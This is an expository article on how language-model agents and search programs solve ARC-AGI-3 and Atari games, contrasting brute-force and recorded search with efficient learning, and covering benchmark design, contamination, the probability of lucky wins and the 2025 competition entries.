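# Brute-force search and efficient learning in language-model agents on novel interactive tasks

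## Interactive tasks with unknown rules, and what an agent spends on them

An AI agent is a program that acts on a system, called its environment, observes the result and acts again. The environment may be a game, a website or a code repository. In a language-model agent, a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) chooses the actions. Much of the work people give these agents comes with instructions. In interactive tasks with unknown rules, the agent has no instructions and must find out what its actions do and, in some tasks, what its goal is.

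An agent can complete such a task by working out the rules and planning with them, or by trying moves until something works. Suppose two agents clear the same level of an unfamiliar game, one after 12 actions and the other after 12,000. If a test records only success, both pass, and nobody can tell from the result whether either agent learned how the game works, or whether the second would need another 12,000 actions for the next level. Recording the number of actions would provide some evidence, though even a count of 12 isn't conclusive, because the agent may have been lucky or remembered a solution.

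### How a language model comes to act

The state of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, which may contain less than the full state. For example, a game can track a player's remaining lives without showing the number. An action is one move that can change the environment. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, which is a signal of how well the agent is doing. An attempt is one run from a starting state until success, failure or a reset. A reset returns the environment to a starting state.

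A language model can only produce text, so software called a harness connects it to the environment. On each turn, the harness gives the model the current observation, a standing prompt and some record of earlier turns. The model replies, usually with some reasoning and then the name of a move. The harness picks out the move, carries it out, collects the new observation and starts again. Reasoning steps are not actions because they do not change the environment.

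Small choices in this loop can affect whether the record of a game shows the model's own play. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, provides sample agents for its games. One picks moves at random, and another passes the game state to a language model and keeps a history of at most ten messages. If the model's reply contains no valid move, the sample code raises an error and the game ends, so ARC Prize suggests that developers fall back on a random valid move or repeat the last one. This is sensible, but it means that some of the recorded moves may be random rather than chosen by the model.

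A harness also controls the model's memory. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a fairly elaborate set-up in which the model receives, at each decision, the system prompt, the current grid as both text and an image, the recent history, and an overview of stored memories, skills and helper agents. Simpler changes can have large effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no frontier model on the public leaderboard had cleared level two or any later level of the game cd82. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all six levels when the harness retained its earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations. This is a developer's account of its own product on one game, but the model and the game were the same in both set-ups, so a score depends on the harness as well as the model.

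### Why the task has to be new

A task is novel for an agent when the agent must discover the rules, the goal or both. A programmer's assistant fixing a reported bug in an unfamiliar repository knows the goal but must discover how the code works. Someone who knows how chess pieces move but has never heard of checkmate must discover the goal. Novelty depends on the agent's history as much as on the task, so evaluators care about first contact, an agent's first encounter with an environment.

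On a familiar task, learning and recall can produce the same moves. The Foundation released a harness, described in its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded human play. This works because the games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The harness needs no knowledge of the rules, yet it can use as few actions as the person it copies, so a low action count does not rule out recall.

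A model may also recall a benchmark's conventions rather than specific puzzles. The Foundation's earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The Foundation kept the official test puzzles private, but when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark assigns those colours to those numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The Foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It suspects that training on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or incidentally, had reduced the need to adapt at test time. The colour names are good evidence that the model knew the benchmark's conventions, but they do not establish that it had seen any particular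 private puzzle.

In its *ARC-AGI-3* overview page from the preview period, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that earlier agents for Atari games could not generalise beyond memorised pixels, and that the field ignored efficiency and had no true hidden test set. To address these problems, it commissioned new games and kept most of them hidden.

### The ARC-AGI-3 format

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that the Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. An action may produce several frames in a row, for instance when an object slides across the screen. The game does not change between actions, so an agent can reason for a second or an hour before its next move.

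A game offers some or all of seven controls: five keys, an undo that returns to the previous state, and a click on any of 4,096 cells. At each turn, ARC Prize tells the agent which controls the game accepts, but not which cells respond to a click. In a game with every control available, the agent has 4,102 possible moves per turn, many of which may do nothing.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, deliberately easy enough that the designers accept that random play will sometimes clear it. Later levels combine mechanics that the player met earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes three of the early games. In ls20, the player navigates a map and must bring a symbol to a matching object, but the symbol has to go through several transformations before it fits. In ft09, the player matches patterns that sometimes overlap. In vc33, the player shifts volume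 between objects until they reach set heights. Players get none of this description when they start. The games' informal names are also secret because a name might reveal the goal, so the public sees only four-character codes.

The prompt for official tests opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This indicates that there is a game and that it can be won, but the model has to discover what counts as winning. Four of the keys correspond to up, down, left and right, though their effects vary by game. After every move, according to ARC Prize's documentation, the agent receives its cumulative progress and a status such as win or game over. Finishing a level is in effect the only reward, and the agent gets no signal that it is getting closer to finishing one.

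The designers also limited the prior knowledge a player could use. The games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". To check that the games differ from one another, the Foundation tested whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the pair was probably too similar. This is a sensible test of overlap within the collection, but it cannot show that a game is unlike everything in a language model's training data, which nobody outside the developer can inspect.

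The Foundation divides the games into a public set of 25, a semi-private set of 55 and a fully private set of 55. The public games are demonstrations, and the Foundation does not report scores on them on its official leaderboard. It uses the semi-private games to test commercial models. Those models run on their developers' servers, which creates a small risk that the games will leak. The Foundation uses the fully private games for its competition and shares them with very few partners. The semi-private and fully private games are harder than the public ones for both people and machines, and share few mechanics with them. Tuning an agent on the public games should therefore help it less on the private ones.

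The Foundation wanted the benchmark to reward efficient learning, and it treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent must explore each game, discover what winning looks like and carry what it learns into harder levels. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent's action count with that of people playing the same game for the first time. The best frontier model scored under 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

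### Actions, attempts and computation

An agent on an unfamiliar task draws on three budgets, and it can be frugal with one while it is lavish with another.

The first is environment actions. Every move that affects the game counts, including an undo. ARC Prize distinguishes exploration actions, which a player takes to learn the rules, from execution actions, which carry out a plan. Only the total is directly observable, because a single move can serve both purposes. StochasticGoose, the program that won the preview competition in August 2025, used 255,964 actions and completed 18 levels. That is more than 14,000 actions per completed level, counting those it used on levels it never finished, so the 12,000-action agent imagined above is not exaggerated.

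Attempts are a separate budget from actions. Twelve thousand actions might be one long attempt or 600 attempts of 20 actions each, and the difference matters wherever a failed attempt does damage. Resetting a game does almost no harm, but an agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer. Tests differ in how they limit attempts and in what they call an attempt. The Foundation gave its human testers a single play session per game, which it called one "attempt", but let them restart the current level whenever they liked. Here, each of those restarts counts as a new attempt at the level. The mode that ARC Prize requires for competition entries likewise lets an agent open each game only once and restart levels but not the whole game.

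The third budget is computation, the processing used to choose moves. Evaluators measure it in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), time or money, and the official leaderboard plots it as cost beside the score. An agent can use more computation to take fewer actions. If it has built a good world model, a representation of how the environment responds to actions, it can try thousands of moves in its reasoning or in code and then make only the dozen that work, and only those dozen count as actions.

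The Foundation made what it calls an "opinionated decision" to use the number of actions as its only measure of the resources an agent uses, because people and machines both press keys and the presses are easy to compare. An agent can therefore spend any amount on computation without losing points. ARC Prize reports that one run of GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games. This is much more than the Foundation paid its human testers, who received roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

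The budgets also constrain each other during a test. Because a full evaluation of a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a rule that stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. Under that rule, an agent that needs 12,000 actions to clear a level would fail if people typically clear it in fewer than 2,400, even though the same agent would pass without the limit.

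"Brute force" can refer to any of the three budgets, and writers often don't specify which one they mean. When the Foundation admitted that players could brute-force some of its preview games, it meant random search that used up environment actions. The Foundation also uses the term for the winner of its 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, which solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Those puzzles are static, so the program used computation rather than environment actions, searching through combinations of hand-written operations. A coding agent that submits one patch after another until the tests pass is using brute force in attempts, even if it writes each patch with little thought and few edits. From here on, "brute-force search" without a qualifier means finding a solution by trying many environment actions without working out the rules, and the other two kinds are called "brute force in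 attempts" and "brute force in computation".

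## Why blind search succeeds given enough tries

In blind search, the simplest kind of brute-force search, the agent picks actions at random or in a fixed order and ignores the results of earlier tries. It works because even a tiny chance of success per try becomes a near certainty over enough tries. The number of tries needed depends on the puzzle and on what happens after a failure, such as whether the agent keeps its progress.

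### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent presses buttons at random and each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails an attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next, the agent fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, which evaluators of language models call pass@k, is therefore:

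1 − (1 − p)^k

For any p above zero, this approaches 1 as k grows.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent needs an average of M = 1/p attempts to succeed. It always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails, is back where it started, and needs another M attempts on average. So M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p. When p is small, half of all searches finish within about 0.69/p attempts, while one in twenty takes more than about 3/p.

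In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation puts the chance that random play wins the first level of ls20, the map game, at exactly 1 in 355. A random player therefore needs 355 attempts on average, and it learns nothing about how the game works from them. It has an even chance of winning within 246 attempts and a 95% chance within 1,062. The Foundation wanted its game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. At that speed, 1,062 attempts take less than two minutes, assuming 100 actions per attempt and one frame per action.

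The formula holds only if p stays the same and the attempts are independent. A random player in a game that always resets to the same state meets both conditions, but other players may not. A program that works through a list of action sequences never repeats a failure, so it finishes sooner than the formula predicts. A program that always plays the same moves in a deterministic game will fail every time if it fails once. A language model may fall between these two programs, because its choices vary but it can return to the same mistaken idea on every attempt.

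### How the designers checked for lucky wins

The Foundation calculated the figure of 1 in 355 from a graph of the level, rather than by playing the level many times and counting wins. Each point in the graph is a distinct state of the game, and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. The software merges routes that reach the same state. A random player's chance of winning from a given state is the average of its chances from the states that the available actions lead to, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Solving these equations for every state gives the exact probability of winning from the start. When a level has too many states to map, the software can still calculate bounds on that probability.

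The designers set a limit that random play should solve a level no more than 1 time in 10,000. Random play solves the first level of ls20 at 28 times that rate, but that level is a tutorial, where the designers accept lucky wins. Even on a level exactly at the limit, a random player has a 50% chance of succeeding within 6,932 attempts and a 95% chance within 29,956.

The Foundation also tested the games with random players. One test ran for up to 50,000 steps and required that the players beat no level. Another ran for 1,000,000 steps and required that they beat no level after the tutorial. In a third run, the players took 1,000,000 steps across all levels, mainly to find crashes and other defects.

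The 50,000-step check is hard to reconcile with the tolerance for lucky tutorial wins. At 100 actions per attempt, the check allows 500 attempts. With ls20's odds per attempt, a random player would win at least once about 76% of the time. The Foundation presumably made exceptions for tutorials.

At the same 100 actions per attempt, the longer check of 1,000,000 steps allows only 10,000 attempts. A level that random play wins 1 time in 10,000 would go unbeaten in 37% of such checks, and a level it wins three times as often would go unbeaten in 5%. A run of this length without a win therefore can't show that a level meets the limit, so the graph calculation is better evidence where the software can do it.

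### Long sequences and saved progress

Blind search fails when success depends on a long run of correct choices. If each turn offers four actions, only one sequence of 15 moves wins, and any wrong move ends the attempt, a random player has a 1 in 4^15 chance of winning, or about one in a billion. The first level of ls20 is about as hard for a random player as choosing four or five such moves correctly in a row (1 in 256 for four, 1 in 1,024 for five).

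A wide choice of actions has a similar effect. If a player must click two particular cells out of 4,096, one after the other, random clicking succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. If each target is an object that covers 64 cells, the odds improve to 1 in 4,096. Random play also does better when a level has many solutions and stray moves don't prevent success.

Saving progress can make a long task feasible for blind search. Imagine a game with five levels, each with ls20's odds of 1 in 355. If the game saves each completed level, the average numbers of attempts per level add up, and a random player needs 5 × 355 = 1,775 attempts on average. If every failure sends the player back to the start of the game, the player must win all five levels in a single run, so the probabilities multiply and the average rises to 355^5, or about 5.6 trillion attempts. At 100 actions per attempt and 1,000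 actions per second, the game takes about three minutes with saved progress and almost 18,000 years without it.

ARC-AGI-3 saves progress between levels. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the reset action restarts only the current level, counts as an action, and can't return the agent to a level it has completed. If a six-level game had a tutorial with ls20's odds and five other levels at the limit of 1 in 10,000, a random player would finish it after 50,355 attempts on average. A computer can make that many attempts if nobody limits or counts its actions.

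Checkpoints inside a level help in the same way. In the level with 15 forced moves, a checkpoint after every fifth correct move cuts the average from a billion attempts to 3 × 4^5 = 3,072, and one after every correct move cuts it to 60. The agent needs no memory because the environment saves its progress.

An undo action is less useful to a blind searcher, which is as likely to undo a good move as a bad one. It helps more when the agent can see that it has just made a mistake. If every wrong move visibly damages the player's position, an agent with undo can find the 15 moves one at a time. ARC-AGI-3 offers undo in some games but gives no signal of progress between levels, so an agent often can't tell which moves to undo.

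Free resets let an agent make more attempts, since a failure wastes only time, but they don't change the chance of success on any one attempt. In software work, a coding agent can often restore an earlier version of a repository, run the tests again, and keep whichever changes pass. Trial and error may therefore get it through a long task that it would fail if each mistake were permanent.

### Determinism and the Brute

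An agent can make its own checkpoints by recording its actions, but only in a deterministic environment, where replaying them leads back to the same state. Irpan (2018), in *go explore*, a blog post about an exploration algorithm, lists replay as one of three ways to return to an earlier state. The agent can also reset the environment directly to that state or learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that can reach it. Learning a policy works in any environment but needs the most experience.

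*Frog Soup* (2025) describes a depth-first search for the Atari game Frogger that cloned the game state at every frame and explored each of the five available actions. Depending on the starting frame, the search could guide the frog across the road and two rows into the river within 35 simulated steps, which took 90 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. It had no learned policy, but it could return to any earlier position and try a different action.

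Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that Atari games are deterministic because programmers often had to store a fixed starting number for the random number generator in the game cartridge. Some games then drew numbers continuously while the title screen was showing, so people got different games because they waited for different lengths of time before pressing start. A program that always starts at the same moment gets the same game every time.

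*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues) introduced a platform for testing programs on Atari games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits the platform's determinism. The Brute relies on each game always starting in the same state, and on most individual moves mattering little compared with the general direction of play.

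The Brute stores a tree of every history it has played, where a history is the complete sequence of actions and observations since the last reset. When an attempt ends, the algorithm works backwards along the path it took and records, at each point, the highest total reward that any known continuation has produced. It assigns minus infinity to untried actions, so its estimates never exceed what it has achieved. On the next attempt, it follows the best path found so far, occasionally taking a random action in case there is a better one. It does this less often at points it has visited many times, which concentrates the search on the later parts of promising paths.

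The Brute keeps records, so it is not strictly a blind search, but it learns very little about the game. If it reaches the same position by two routes, it stores two unrelated histories and cannot use what it finds on one route when it follows the other. Determinism makes up for much of this, because trying an action once shows what it will always do at that point.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two methods that learn to choose actions from what is on the screen. Deep Q-Networks (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, while Sarsa(λ) estimates values from a set of hand-designed visual features. Each agent played for 50 million frames, or more than nine days of continuous play, and Machado and colleagues averaged its scores over the last 100 games. They tested the agents on the ordinary deterministic games and then on a version with some randomness,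 called sticky actions. Each cell below gives the deterministic score followed by the score with sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

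On the deterministic games, the Brute beat both learning methods at Asterix and Space Invaders and lost to both at the other three. In Freeway, where the player scores only by crossing a busy road, it averaged about one point per game against about 32 for each learning method, probably because near-random play seldom completes a crossing. These five games understate how well the approach could do. Machado and colleagues note that Bellemare and colleagues, using a different evaluation protocol, had found the Brute ahead of the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

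### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues propose sticky actions as a remedy. At each time step, there is a 25% chance that the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. The rules and controls stay the same, but replaying a recorded sequence of actions no longer reliably produces the same result.

Many tries make blind search more likely to succeed, but many actions make replay more likely to fail, because each action is another chance for the sequence to go wrong. If every action differs from the one before it, a sequence of 20 actions goes exactly as planned with probability 0.75^20, or about 1 in 315. For 100 actions, the probability is about 3 in 10 trillion. An agent that responds to the current screen can see that its last move did not happen as intended and choose again from the new position, while the Brute has to start a new branch of its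 tree.

The results in the table are good evidence that the Brute's scores depended on determinism. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its Asterix score and 90% of its Space Invaders score, while DQN lost at most 11% in any game and Sarsa(λ) at most 19%. The results are weaker evidence that DQN and Sarsa(λ) understood the games, since an agent can respond sensibly to many screens without any model of the rules.

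A common, milder remedy is to start each game with a random number of no-ops, turns in which the agent does nothing. This changes the starting position but leaves the rest of the game deterministic, and Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still perform well. Hausknecht and Stone had already compared several kinds of randomness using two agents, one that had memorised action sequences and one that had trained with some randomness. Of these, repeating actions at random hurt the memorising agent the most and the other agent the least, while random starts hurt both.

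Sticky actions became a default setting in Dopamine, a software framework for research on learning agents. According to *Dopamine* (2018), they usually lower agents' scores but preserve the ranking of the two agents it compares. But *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that many recent papers still used no-ops.

The ARC Prize Foundation kept its games deterministic. It checks their quality by replaying recorded games and confirming that they end the same way. Sticky actions would make replay less reliable, but they would also make the games harder for people and machines to learn, because a player who pressed left and moved right would have to work out whether this was a rule or an accident. The Foundation relies instead on hidden games and counting actions.

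### Eventual success as evidence of understanding

An observation is evidence for one explanation over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. To judge how strongly a success indicates that an agent understands the game, an evaluator therefore needs to know how often an agent would succeed with and without that understanding.

The table compares an agent that understands ls20's first level well enough to win an assumed 90% of its attempts with a random player that wins 1 in 355. It shows the chance that each wins at least once within a given number of attempts. The last column gives the probability that an agent understands the level, for an evaluator who initially thought it equally likely to understand the level or play randomly, and then learned only that it had won at least once.

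| Attempts allowed | Agent that understands | Random player | Ratio | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.28% | 320 | 99.7% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 2.8% | 36 | 97% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 25% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 355 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,062 | nearly 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |

With one attempt, an agent that understands the task is about 320 times as likely to succeed as a random player, so success is strong evidence of understanding. More attempts barely help that agent, which was already very likely to succeed, but they steadily raise the random player's chance of success. After 1,062 attempts, both are almost certain to have succeeded, so eventual success is almost no evidence of understanding.

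This argument assumes that the agent without understanding has a real chance of success and enough attempts to use it. If either assumption fails, an eventual success can still be strong evidence of understanding. In the level with 15 forced moves, a random player given 1,000 attempts would win about once in a million such trials, so luck would be a poor explanation for a win. An evaluator therefore has to compare the number of attempts with 1/p, the average number a random player needs to win the same task.

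Evaluators usually know more than whether an agent eventually won, and the number of the winning attempt is especially useful. A win on the first attempt and a win on the 900th both count as successes within 1,062 attempts, but the early win is far more likely for an agent that understands the task than for one that guesses. A few early failures don't prove that an agent is guessing, because an agent that is learning the rules may lose several attempts while it explores. Even a win on the first attempt may come from a memorised solution.

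Attempts can also be spread across many agents, which makes them easier to overlook. The winner of the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), mostly with variations of brute-force program search. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't apply exactly, because the teams were not guessing blindly and their entries were not independent. Still, 913 teams gave each puzzle many more chances to be solved than one team would have.

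## Search that keeps a record of what it has tried

Recorded search is brute-force search that remembers visited states and tried actions to avoid repeating them. In the level with 15 forced moves and four actions per turn, a random player wins about once in a billion attempts. A player that records each fatal move can restart, replay the moves that worked and try something else where it failed. It makes an average of 1.5 wrong choices at each of the 15 turns, and three at most, so it needs about 24 attempts on average and never more than 46. These attempts take an average of 195 actions in total, including replayed moves. The player still doesn't know why the winning moves win, and the method depends on the game being deterministic and revealing each mistake immediately.

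Recorded search falls between random play and learning. A random player never changes how it chooses actions. A recorded search changes its choices with experience, but only in states it has already visited. If pushing left did nothing in one state, the search will not push left there again, but it will try the same useless push in every new state. A learner generalises, so what happens in one state affects what it does in states it has never seen.

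The Brute is a recorded search that stores histories. Storing states instead leaves far fewer possibilities to try. On an open map of 10 by 10 squares, a player who can move in four directions has about a billion possible sequences of 15 moves, but only 100 positions and 400 combinations of position and move. Go-Explore, the algorithm in *First return, then explore*, keeps an archive of the states it has discovered, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, credit Go-Explore with scoring 25% higher than a human expert on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards. Their own program searches ARC-AGI-3 games in a similar way and involves no training.

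### From a frame to a graph

The graph explorer first divides each frame into segments, which are connected areas of a single colour. In a game controlled by clicks, it then chooses among a modest number of segments instead of 4,096 cells. This assumes that clicking anywhere on an object has the same effect.

Next, the program looks for a status bar and masks it. In the preview games, the bar showed how many steps remained before the level restarted. If the bar stayed in the picture, moving left and then right would return the player to the same place with a shorter bar, and the program would count this as a new state.

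The program then computes a hash of the masked frame and uses this short code to identify the state. Identical masked frames have identical hashes, so the program can quickly tell whether it has been in a state before.

In click games, the program also sorts the segments into five tiers by how likely they are to be buttons or other objects that respond, based on their size, their shape and how much their colour stands out. Probable status bars go into the last tier, so the program clicks on them only after it has tried everything else.

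The program records states and tested actions in a graph, like the one that the Foundation's software builds to calculate the odds of a lucky win. It chooses its next action by a simple rule:

1. If the current state has untested actions in the tiers allowed so far, pick one of them at random.
2. Otherwise, take the shortest known route to a state that has one.
3. If no reachable state has one, allow the next tier and start again.

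The program can't jump to a stored state, so every step of the walk in the second rule counts as an action. The procedure doesn't represent a goal. The program finishes a level when one of the actions it tests happens to complete it.

### What the record gained

Rudakov and colleagues tested the explorer on the 2025 preview's six games, 52 levels in all. They followed the preview competition's limits of eight hours for three games and ten steps per second, which allow at most 96,000 actions per game. Over five runs, the explorer solved a median of 14 levels on the three public games and 16 on the three private ones, 30 in total.

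They also compared the graph explorer with simpler programs and a language-model agent at 4,000 actions per game. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write Python code that interacted with the game. It had to wait for the model before each action, so it managed only about 4,000 actions per game in the official evaluation. On the private games, the agent solved 5 levels, random play solved 6 and the graph explorer solved 10. On the public games, random play solved 3 levels and the graph explorer solved 9, but the agent has no published result.

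Much of the explorer's advantage on the public games came from choosing clicks among segments instead of cells. A random player that did the same solved five levels of vc33 and two of ft09, as many as the full explorer. The graph helped more on as66, a private game, where the full explorer solved seven levels. A version without the graph solved four. It preferred untested actions in its current state but could not plan a route to untested actions in other states.

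The GPT-4.1 agent completed 5 levels in a single run, while random play completed a median of 6 over five runs. This suggests that the agent's reasoning gained it little, at least in levels completed, but a single run isn't enough to show that it was worse than guessing. The result is also weak evidence about much stronger recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Raising the explorer's limit from 4,000 actions per game to 96,000 added only 11 levels to the 19 it had already solved. In Rudakov and colleagues' results, the number of actions needed varied widely between levels. The explorer cleared the first level of ls20 in a median of 124 actions. A random player with a 1 in 355 chance per attempt would need about 35,500 actions, at 100 per attempt, though this comparison is rough because the odds come from the 2026 version of the game. In vc33, the explorer took 9 actions on the first level, 69,000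 on the sixth and 917 on the eighth. The sixth level requires about 50 actions, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, so the explorer used more than a thousand times that number.

### Where the explorer fails

The explorer's work grows in proportion to the number of states, and each feature a level adds multiplies that number. In ls20, where the player must match a key to the exit, the second level adds pellets that extend the player's time, and the third adds colour to the key. If the map has 100 squares and the key has four possible shapes, there are 400 states. Five pellets, each either present or eaten, multiply this by 32, and four colours multiply it by four again. That makes 51,200 states with four moves in each, or 204,800 combinations to test, which is more than twice the explorer's entire budget. A player who understands that the key must match the exit can ignore nearly all of them. Rudakov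 and colleagues' explorer solved the second level in a median of 3,200 actions and never solved the third.

Hidden state causes a different failure. If a door opens on the third push and the first two pushes leave the screen unchanged, the explorer will rule out the push after one try and never open the door. The Foundation's software avoids this problem when it maps a level because it identifies each state by both the frame and the game's hidden variables. A player has only the frame, which by the eighth level of ls20 shows only part of the map. Masking the status bar also hides relevant information, because the same move can have a different result when it is the last one before a restart.

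Randomness would also make the record inaccurate. With sticky actions, the environment would sometimes skip the chosen action, but the explorer would still mark it as tested and might not try it again, even if it needed that action. Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail in environments with randomness or partial observability.

A bug in the competition entry shows how much the search depends on a complete record. The program did not mark an action as tested if the action caused a reset, so whenever such an action was the nearest untested one, the program kept returning to it and triggering the reset. The entry completed 12 private levels in the official evaluation, compared with a median of 16 in the corrected runs. The 12 is the only one of these results that ARC Prize measured itself.

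### The 2025 preview competition

The competition ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025. Teams developed their agents on three public games, and ARC Prize tested them on three private ones, which had 25 levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* page describes the aim as completing the most levels. The number of actions only broke ties. ARC Prize also calculated an efficiency score by comparing each agent's actions per level with preliminary data from human players.

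ARC Prize received 12 submissions, tested 8 on the private games and published results for these seven:

| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Neural network that predicts which actions change the frame | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | State graph and a learned ranking of actions | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Rudakov and colleagues' graph explorer | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
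| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | GPT-4.1 writing code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose ranked first by both levels completed and efficiency, but the two rankings otherwise have little in common. The four entries that completed the most levels all relied on search. Fluxonian ranked fifth by levels but second by efficiency, ahead of Blind Squirrel, which completed more than twice as many levels. Tomas Engine completed a single level in 79 actions but scored slightly higher on efficiency than the graph explorer, which completed 12.

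The efficiency score makes the language-model agents look better, but it doesn't show that they understood the games. In the comparison above, random play completed one more level than Fluxonian, the GPT-4.1 agent, with almost the same number of actions. ARC Prize's table doesn't include a purely random player, so it doesn't show how much of Fluxonian's 8.04% an agent could get by guessing.

### What StochasticGoose learned

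StochasticGoose is harder to classify than the graph explorer because it learns. Its lead developer, Dries Smit, explains how he chose the design in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an interview with his team at the research company Tufa Labs. He had two weeks and only three public games, too few to train on in advance without overfitting. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, also made little sense because an agent could not replay a level it had finished.

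Smit first tried to build a program that predicted the next frame and explored wherever its predictions were poor. He couldn't get this working in time, so he assumed more crudely that any change in the frame was interesting. StochasticGoose trains a small neural network during play to predict which actions will change the current frame, and favours those actions. In a replay of vc33, it spends nearly 350 moves on clicks that mostly do nothing, then starts clicking the things that respond.

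Unlike the graph explorer, the network can apply what it learned from earlier clicks to a frame it has never seen. Even this slight knowledge saves a lot of guessing in a click game. If 1 cell in 64 responds, a player who clicks only on those cells makes effective moves 64 times as often as one who clicks at random, and is about 262,000 times as likely to hit on a particular sequence of three effective clicks.

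But the network predicts only whether an action will change the frame, not what the next frame will look like, so StochasticGoose can't compare two effective actions or plan two moves ahead. It also has no representation of the goal. If the designers changed what counted as winning a level, the program would keep choosing actions the same way until it happened to win. Smit says that nothing in it encodes the idea of a maze. In a maze, it could learn that walking into a wall does nothing, but it would be as likely to pace back and forth along a corridor, which changes the frame at every step, as to head for the exit.

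Blind Squirrel builds a graph of states and removes actions that loop back to earlier states or change nothing. When it finishes a level, it labels each state it passed through with its distance from the end. It then retrains a small image-recognition network on these labels to rank actions by how well they lead towards the next milestone. Because it learns about goals only after reaching one, its first win on any new kind of level still has to come from exploration. The ranking helps later only if progress on the next level looks similar.

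The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls both programs "informed search" and describes them as exploring widely "in the hope of encountering a winning combination by chance". This fairly describes how they finished levels. StochasticGoose learned one regularity about each game's controls, which made its guesses much better, but it still found its solutions by guessing. Smit calls the approach brute force and says he built it to do as well as possible in the competition, and that it was not the kind of solution the benchmark's creator had in mind.

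### The 2026 games and the Kaggle contest

Smit says that ARC Prize hardened the 2026 games against his method. In the preview, an action with no effect left the whole frame unchanged, including the timer bar. In the new games, the bar moves after any valid action, so StochasticGoose can no longer use frame changes to tell which actions have an effect. Masking the bar, as the graph explorer does, might fix this. The new emphasis on efficiency is a more serious obstacle for recorded search, because an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline now scores 1% for the level. If the baseline on vc33's sixth level were 50 actions, the graph explorer would score about 0.00005% for its 69,000.

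Direct measurements of the preview programs on the new games are scarce. In its episode notes for the interview, MLST says StochasticGoose "collapsed" once ARC Prize added efficiency scoring and unseen games. Smit should know, since he moved on to a different method, but "collapsed" is not a measured score, and MLST discloses that Tufa Labs sponsors the show.

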